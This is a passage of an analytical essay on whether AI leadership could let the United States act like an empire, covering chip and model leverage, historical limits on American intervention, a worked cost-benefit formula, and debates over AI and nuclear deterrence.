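In October 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and China are building empires out of AI. They define an empire as a state whose authority extends over distant peoples without their explicit consent. They say Washington and Beijing can make others dependent without coercion, because everyone wants advanced AI and few can produce it.

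Some argue that AI differs from ordinary software, which companies could copy almost for free. Better models need more computing power, which requires scarce chips, energy, minerals and capital, and countries below some minimum cannot compete. Control stays at the centre, while Congo and Indonesia supply minerals and Kenya and the Philippines supply poorly paid data workers. A government may run public services on a model it cannot inspect, and a company may build its product on a connection that the owner can reprice or close overnight. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) relates their comparison of AI with the silver that sustained Habsburg Spain.

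Their best historical parallel is Britain, whose power in the nineteenth century rested less on the land it ruled than on coaling stations, the Suez Canal, undersea telegraph cables and London's banks. They accept Lundestad's description of the American order after 1945 as an empire by invitation, but add that it rested on the dollar, military bases and nuclear protection. AI would give the dominant country more things it could supply to others or cut off. They also think China planned its position, while the United States reached its own through private investment and improvised controls. They argue that empires of this kind tend to exhaust themselves because a state can seldom afford technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare at once.

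The comparison with empire explains why initial consent does not settle the matter, since a country may choose an American system freely and find five years later that leaving would be ruinous. But "empire" overstates the present situation. Shamir notes that users often prefer cheaper Chinese models that do the job, and a customer with a second supplier is harder to command. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese translation, includes an editors' note objecting that applying the word to China reflects Western bias. Watt, who writes on the European economy, complains that the article barely mentions Europe or the chokeholds it might have. He also doubts that debt in a country's own currency is as crushing a burden as the argument requires. The word would fit much better if China fell far behind, the outcome that advocates of an American lead want.

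### A public good or leverage in reserve

On a favourable reading, the United States provides something useful to almost everyone and attaches reasonable conditions. People in most countries can use models that cost billions of dollars to build. The tightest controls apply to a rival with a large army, the tier rule never took effect, and the June order lasted less than three weeks. On a less favourable reading, the United States encourages dependence because it may want to use that dependence. Huang successfully argued for selling chips to China on the grounds that dependence served American interests, and the Action Plan recommended tariffs on partners that did not follow American export controls.

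Both readings fit most of the evidence, because a government that held leverage in reserve would also behave generously until it wanted something. The history of GPS suggests how to tell them apart. The American military built the system, let the world use it for free, and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. President Clinton ended that practice in 2000, and in 2007 the government said it would buy new satellites without the feature. Washington could still jam the signal in a war, but it had given up an easy way to degrade everyone's service at once. Europe still built its own satellite navigation system.

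The equivalent for AI would be a commitment that limits Washington's freedom somewhat. It could publish the criteria for restricting a model, give allies notice and allow appeals. It could let trusted governments hold copies of important models on machines they control, as the withdrawn tier rule would have allowed for some partners. The Oxford Internet Institute suggests that public contracts guarantee continued access, with a fallback and penalties if the service stops. Such terms would help if a company changed its mind, but no American company can promise to disobey an American export order. Microsoft has told Europeans that it would go to court, which is about all a company can do. Binding the government itself would take an act of Congress or a treaty.

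Using chips and models to pressure countries over unrelated matters would count heavily against the public-good reading. In August 2025 Trump threatened to restrict exports of American technology and chips to countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies in ways he thought unfair. This was only a threat, but it had nothing to do with keeping chips from an enemy. The public-good reading would be hard to defend if Washington ever withheld models from Denmark over Greenland, or from an elected Venezuelan government over oil.

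How the United States treats countries that buy both American and Chinese chips would also be informative. When the Commerce Department announced the end of the tier rule, it warned that using Huawei's AI chips "anywhere in the world" could breach American export controls, then softened the wording after China objected. A supplier confident in its product could let a customer in Malaysia or Kenya run Chinese chips next to American ones, so punishing that customer would mean the United States was protecting its control over the supply of chips.

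## What held American power back, and what advanced AI would change

Withholding chips and models is a fairly mild way to use a lead, and the American lead over China is still only a matter of months. With a lead of several years, Washington might do much more or go on much as before, depending partly on what stopped earlier presidents. Better AI would change little if they held back because they thought a coup or a war was wrong, but it could change a great deal if they held back because the burden was too great and AI reduced it.

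### Seven limits on American action

The table gives one case for each of the main limits since 1945.

| Limit | A case where it mattered | Likely effect of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | In 1968 President Johnson refused most of a request for some 206,000 more troops, partly because the Vietnam War was draining American gold | Weaker, especially for raids and cyberattacks |
| Casualties and public opinion | In 1993 President Clinton announced that American troops would leave Somalia, days after 18 American soldiers died in one battle | Much weaker |
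| Local partners | In the 1980s Pakistan's intelligence service chose which Afghan rebels received weapons that the CIA paid for | Weaker for seizing power, less so for governing |
| Exposure | In 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA was secretly funding an American student association, and Johnson's officials hurriedly changed the policy | Unclear |
| Congress | In 1975 fear of Congress kept American aid in Angola's civil war small | Weaker unless Congress updates the law |
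| Allies' bases and consent | In 1986 France and Spain would not let American bombers fly over them to attack Libya | Weaker for bases, but suppliers of chips gain a say |
| Retaliation by rivals | In 1951 President Truman refused to extend the Korean War to China, partly for fear of bringing in the Soviet Union | Probably little change against nuclear powers |

AI would make some operations much cheaper. Once Washington had a program that could break into one government's networks, using it against the next would cost very little. If AI also made the American economy grow fast, any given war would take a smaller share of it. James Fearon, a political scientist, explains in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that other savings would come more slowly, because even a brilliant plan for a swarm of drones still depends on factories,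 budgets and many small decisions on which people disagree. Long occupations would probably stay expensive for some time.

Of the limits on American power, AI would most weaken the one imposed by casualties, because machines could take over much of the dangerous work. The bombing of Libya in 2011 hints at what could follow. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end hostilities after about 60 days unless Congress approves them. When the bombing passed that mark, the Obama administration argued that it did not count as "hostilities", partly because Americans faced so little danger. But the limit has not always done good. After American soldiers were killed in Somalia, Clinton's government stayed out of Rwanda in 1994 while soldiers and militias killed more than half a million people. A president who could have sent machines might have intervened. Some of the danger could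 also move to the United States if an enemy with its own AI attacked American hospitals or power stations, but that possibility would not protect countries too weak to carry out such an attack.

A coup depends on the target country's own officers, and General Schneider's refusal to cooperate spoiled the American plan for Chile in 1970. AI could do the work of many translators, informants and even fighters, but it cannot supply a ruler whom people accept. Lack of acceptance is one reason about half of the governments that Washington covertly installed later fell. But a client ruler with automated surveillance and robot police might not need much acceptance. Aschenbrenner's fear that AI would free a Chinese dictator from relying on soldiers applies equally to a dictator who answered to Washington.

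Secrets usually came out because someone with inside knowledge revealed them. A member of the student association's staff told *Ramparts* about the CIA's money, and in 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave *The New York Times* the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, which he had worked on. If software did the work of hundreds of officials, fewer people would know enough to object. But computers keep records, and rival intelligence services with good AI would be better at tracing American operations and keen to publicise them.

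In 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers flying from Britain to Libya cross their airspace. The bombers had to take a long detour, but they still reached Libya. With long-range drones and unmanned ships, the United States would need such permission even less. It would, however, need the consent of Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan more, at least until American factories could make advanced chips without them.

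### Congress and covert operations

New covert attempts at regime change were common in the 1950s and 1960s, became rare in the 1970s and increased again under Reagan. The political scientist Gregory Smith argued in 2019 that, before Congress reformed its oversight in the 1970s, presidents started fewer attempts when the other party controlled Congress. Nedal and Schramm (2025) disagree in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, finding that the number of attempts depended on how much attention Congress paid, whichever party controlled it.

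The study measured congressional attention to oversight of the intelligence agencies using about 1.8 million floor speeches from 1945 to 1991. It picked out the speeches that mentioned intelligence, then used a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, to find those about oversight. When attention was high (at its 90th percentile), the estimated chance that Washington would start a covert attempt against a given country in a given year was less than a third of the chance when attention was low (10th percentile). Divided government made no statistically significant difference. Eisenhower, for example, used the CIA freely throughout his eight years in office, even though Democrats controlled both houses of Congress for six of them.

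Their explanation is that any publicity threatens an operation that has to stay secret. In 1974 Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which required the president to report covert operations to six committees. The next year President Ford and Henry Kissinger wanted to arm two factions in Angola against a third that the Soviet Union and Cuba backed. William Colby, the CIA's director, preferred to send money and let the factions buy their own weapons. "I'm scared of the Congress on this," he said, months before Congress passed any law about Angola. The administration did send some aid and relied on partners such as France, Israel and South Africa, but it could not stop the third faction from taking power.

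The statistical result is a correlation, and the Cold War had also eased in the early 1970s, which may have reduced the demand for such operations. The Angolan records make Congress's role more believable, because officials there wanted to do more and named Congress as the obstacle. The effect did not last. In 1980 Congress cut the number of committees that presidents had to inform to two, and Reagan soon began new covert wars. Members of Congress can also push for more intervention, as many in both parties did when they pressed Reagan to give Afghan rebels more help.

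If Congress restrained covert operations mainly by threatening their secrecy, it will be less able to restrain a president who announces his operations on television, as Trump did in 2026. AI would open further gaps in the law, according to *Demonstrating Restraint*. A war powers reform proposed in 2014 would have applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike by machines might involve no service members and last only a few hours. The president normally has to notify the two intelligence committees before a covert operation begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" he can limit that notice to eight congressional leaders, and if he gives no notice beforehand, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase no law defines. Congress could close these gaps with ordinary laws, but it has enacted none of the recent bills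 to strengthen its war powers.

### An illustration with numbers

The figures here are invented to show how the argument works, and do not describe any real operation. Suppose that a government intervenes when

pB > C + (1 − p)L

where p is the chance of success, B is the gain from success, C is the cost of trying and L is the further loss if the attempt fails. Rearranging this gives the break-even chance, above which intervening pays:

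p > (C + L) / (B + L)

Suppose a government gains 2 if an operation succeeds, loses 1 if it fails, and spends 1 on the attempt either way. It breaks even when the chance of success is 2/3, or about 67 percent. If AI cuts the spending to 0.1, the break-even chance falls to 1.1/3, or about 37 percent. O'Rourke found that covert attempts succeeded 39 percent of the time. At those odds, the government would lose 0.83 on average by trying at the old level of spending, so it holds back. At the new level it would gain 0.07, so it goes ahead, even though its goals and its view of other countries have not changed.

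| Case (B = 2 throughout) | C | L | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak target, expensive operation | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Weak target, cheap operation | 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
| Weak target, cheap operation, failure hardly matters | 0.1 | 0.2 | 14% |
| Nuclear-armed target, expensive operation | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Nuclear-armed target, cheap operation | 0.1 | 1,000 | 99.8% |

A 39 percent chance also means about six in ten of the new operations would fail. The people of the target country would bear most of the harm, and the formula leaves out their losses. Officials rarely calculate this neatly, as the reviewers of O'Rourke's book pointed out. But if presidents approve operations that will probably fail whenever they expect to escape blame, operations that risked few American lives and little money would tempt them even more than the formula implies.

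Cheaper operations make almost no difference in the last two rows, because the loss from nuclear retaliation outweighs everything else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a formula with the same structure to a nuclear first strike, and its threshold also rises with the damage that retaliation would do. However, the paper assumes that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, would dominate everyone else and fear no retaliation. Against nuclear-armed rivals, that would be true only if AI made a disarming strike almost certain to succeed.

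### Whether AI could end the fear of retaliation

Fearon thinks this very unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at nearly the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could add decoys or hide weapons on the seabed. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a state could smuggle a small bomb into the attacker's cities as traffickers smuggle drugs. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by running a greater risk. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous, and American superiority has not persuaded it to give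 them up.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI's ability to give one country total dominance will be limited as long as its rivals can strike back. Goldstein and Salib argue in a LawAI article that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, and if it doesn't, everyone will be in grave danger whoever wins.

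The doubts about Fearon's argument are mostly about how long it will hold. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large lead in AI could allow a disarming first strike, which military planners have long considered. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how AI could locate submarines and missiles, and how swarms of autonomous weapons could attack them and their command posts.

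Fearon's countermeasures would work only if the defender had time to build them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, an adversary might find a way to defeat such a submarine before it went to sea. Fearon accepts that how fast a state responds depends on its politics and organisations, so he and his critics disagree more about how quickly countermeasures could be built than about whether they are physically possible.

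Partial erosion of nuclear deterrence would be dangerous too. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states to be more likely to integrate AI in ways that speed up escalation if they are less confident that their forces would survive a first strike. Rivals may also retaliate early by attacking data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues forecast. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews this scenario.

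Even if Fearon is entirely right, his argument applies only to the nine countries with nuclear weapons and, less surely, the allies they have promised to defend. He accepts that AI could help a state take territory from an opponent without nuclear weapons. The last of the seven limits would therefore still restrain the United States in dealing with China and Russia, while most of the other six would do less to restrain it elsewhere.

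### Whether Washington could make a believable promise

China and Russia may not want to bet their survival on Fearon being right. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest consider what rivals would do if they thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and might use it to "trample" them, meaning threaten their existence as states. They might start a war before that happened. That risk would give Washington a selfish reason to convince them that it would leave them alone.

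Past good conduct would not be enough to predict how an AI-dominant United States would act, partly because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The United States now needs allies and fears retaliation, so its current conduct may be a poor guide to how it would act if neither were true. Penalties would also deter it less, since a sum that hurts today might be trivial for a country that AI had made many times richer. The record since 1945 is a little more useful than this suggests, because it includes two sudden gains in relative power, the atomic monopoly and the Soviet collapse. But neither removed most of the limits that an AI lead might weaken.

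A state's "type" is how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage, and the type shift problem is that this can change. Elections can bring in people with different aims, and great power can change the aims of those already in office. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that an aggressive United States with a decisive advantage would harm China ten times as much as a preventive war would. Even if China completely trusted the current American president, it would do better to fight if it saw more than a 10 percent chance that a later government would turn aggressive. After the swings in American policy since 2017, a cautious official in Beijing could easily put the chance higher.

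States usually make promises believable through costly signals, actions they would be unlikely to take unless they meant what they said. A public promise is one such signal, because breaking it damages a state's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and foreign governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them.

Spending money to show goodwill works even less well. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. To avoid the war, the restrained government would pay up to 10. The aggressive one would pay up to 60, because peace would also let it go on to dominate its rivals. The aggressive government would make any payment the restrained one would make, so a rival that saw Washington pay would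 have no evidence of restraint. Spreading the payments over several years does not help.

A promise is more likely to hold if Washington would lose something valuable by breaking it, because even an aggressive government would then have a reason to keep it. The United States might place an asset in escrow, leaving it with a third party that returns it if the promise is kept and keeps it if the promise is broken. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips. Washington could house a large number of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The chips would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, which is a lot to ask of any Congress. An aggressive government might also try to take them back by force, though it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

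The other possibility is to make an attack technically impossible. Developers could train American models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Engineers could build "active shields", weapons that work only in response to an attack or that switch off when they cross a border. Rivals would want proof that Washington had no unrestricted systems in secret data centres, and that the restricted models were not helping to build unrestricted successors. Nobody can supply that proof yet. More ordinary measures include appointing officials with a record of restraint, telling Congress more about secret weapons programmes and adopting a policy against first strikes.

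Patell and Guest conclude that a credible commitment would be very hard to make if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to trample them, though a large political effort and technical breakthroughs might make it possible. In practice rivals will probably be unsure of both. Several weak measures together might then reassure them enough to keep them from starting a war, and the reassurance would need to last only until they caught up. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would rely less on promises and more on making AI infrastructure resilient, so that rivals would gain less from attacking it.

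This reasoning is persuasive for China and Russia but offers little to Cuba or Guatemala, because it gives Washington a reason to reassure only countries that could start a dangerous war. A weaker state would have to hope that a promise made to Beijing also covered it, and great powers have often settled their own differences without offering their neighbours similar terms.

### Abundance and short-lived leads

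AI might also remove some of the reasons for using force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mostly stresses the dangers, but it notes that very fast growth could ease tensions between countries and that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. It also cites Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues that AI cannot end scarcity. Territory, status and influence over neighbours would presumably stay limited however much factories produced.

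The American record gives reason to doubt that greater wealth would make the United States less coercive. When it helped overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954, it was the richest country in the world and did not need Guatemala's land. Its officials feared communism and wanted no defiance in their region, and greater wealth would not have changed either motive. In 2026 the United States was the world's largest oil producer and still wanted a share of Venezuela's oil. Abundance might do more to encourage generosity. PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme, has taken well under 1 percent of the federal budget, and a much richer country could afford many programmes like it, though a president could freeze them as abruptly as PEPFAR was frozen.

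The American lead in AI may not last long enough for any of this to matter. In some of the forecasts that Amadori and colleagues collected, the leading country could keep its advantage indefinitely, or even widen it, once it passed a certain point. But Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes in his chapter of the Perry World House volume that AI companies are years away from being able to keep out the best state hackers. He therefore expects other countries to stay close behind by default, limited mainly by computing power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the tasks at which an American project to dominate AI could fail, including keeping its lead, turning that lead into a decisive advantage, avoiding a war and keeping control of the AI itself.

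Theft alone might not close the gap, because stolen models need chips to run on and China makes far fewer good chips than the United States can buy. But the American atomic monopoly ended much sooner than Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had predicted. A lead in AI could disappear faster, because a spy can copy the model itself, while the Soviet Union had to build its own plants to make bomb fuel even after stealing the design.

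Even a short lead in AI would leave time for operations like the seizure of Maduro, which took minutes, though not for remaking the international order, which takes years. Expecting the lead to shrink could also make Washington either more restrained or more aggressive. Ikenberry's theory predicts that it would accept rules, but the end of the atomic monopoly in 1949 made preventive war more popular among American officials.
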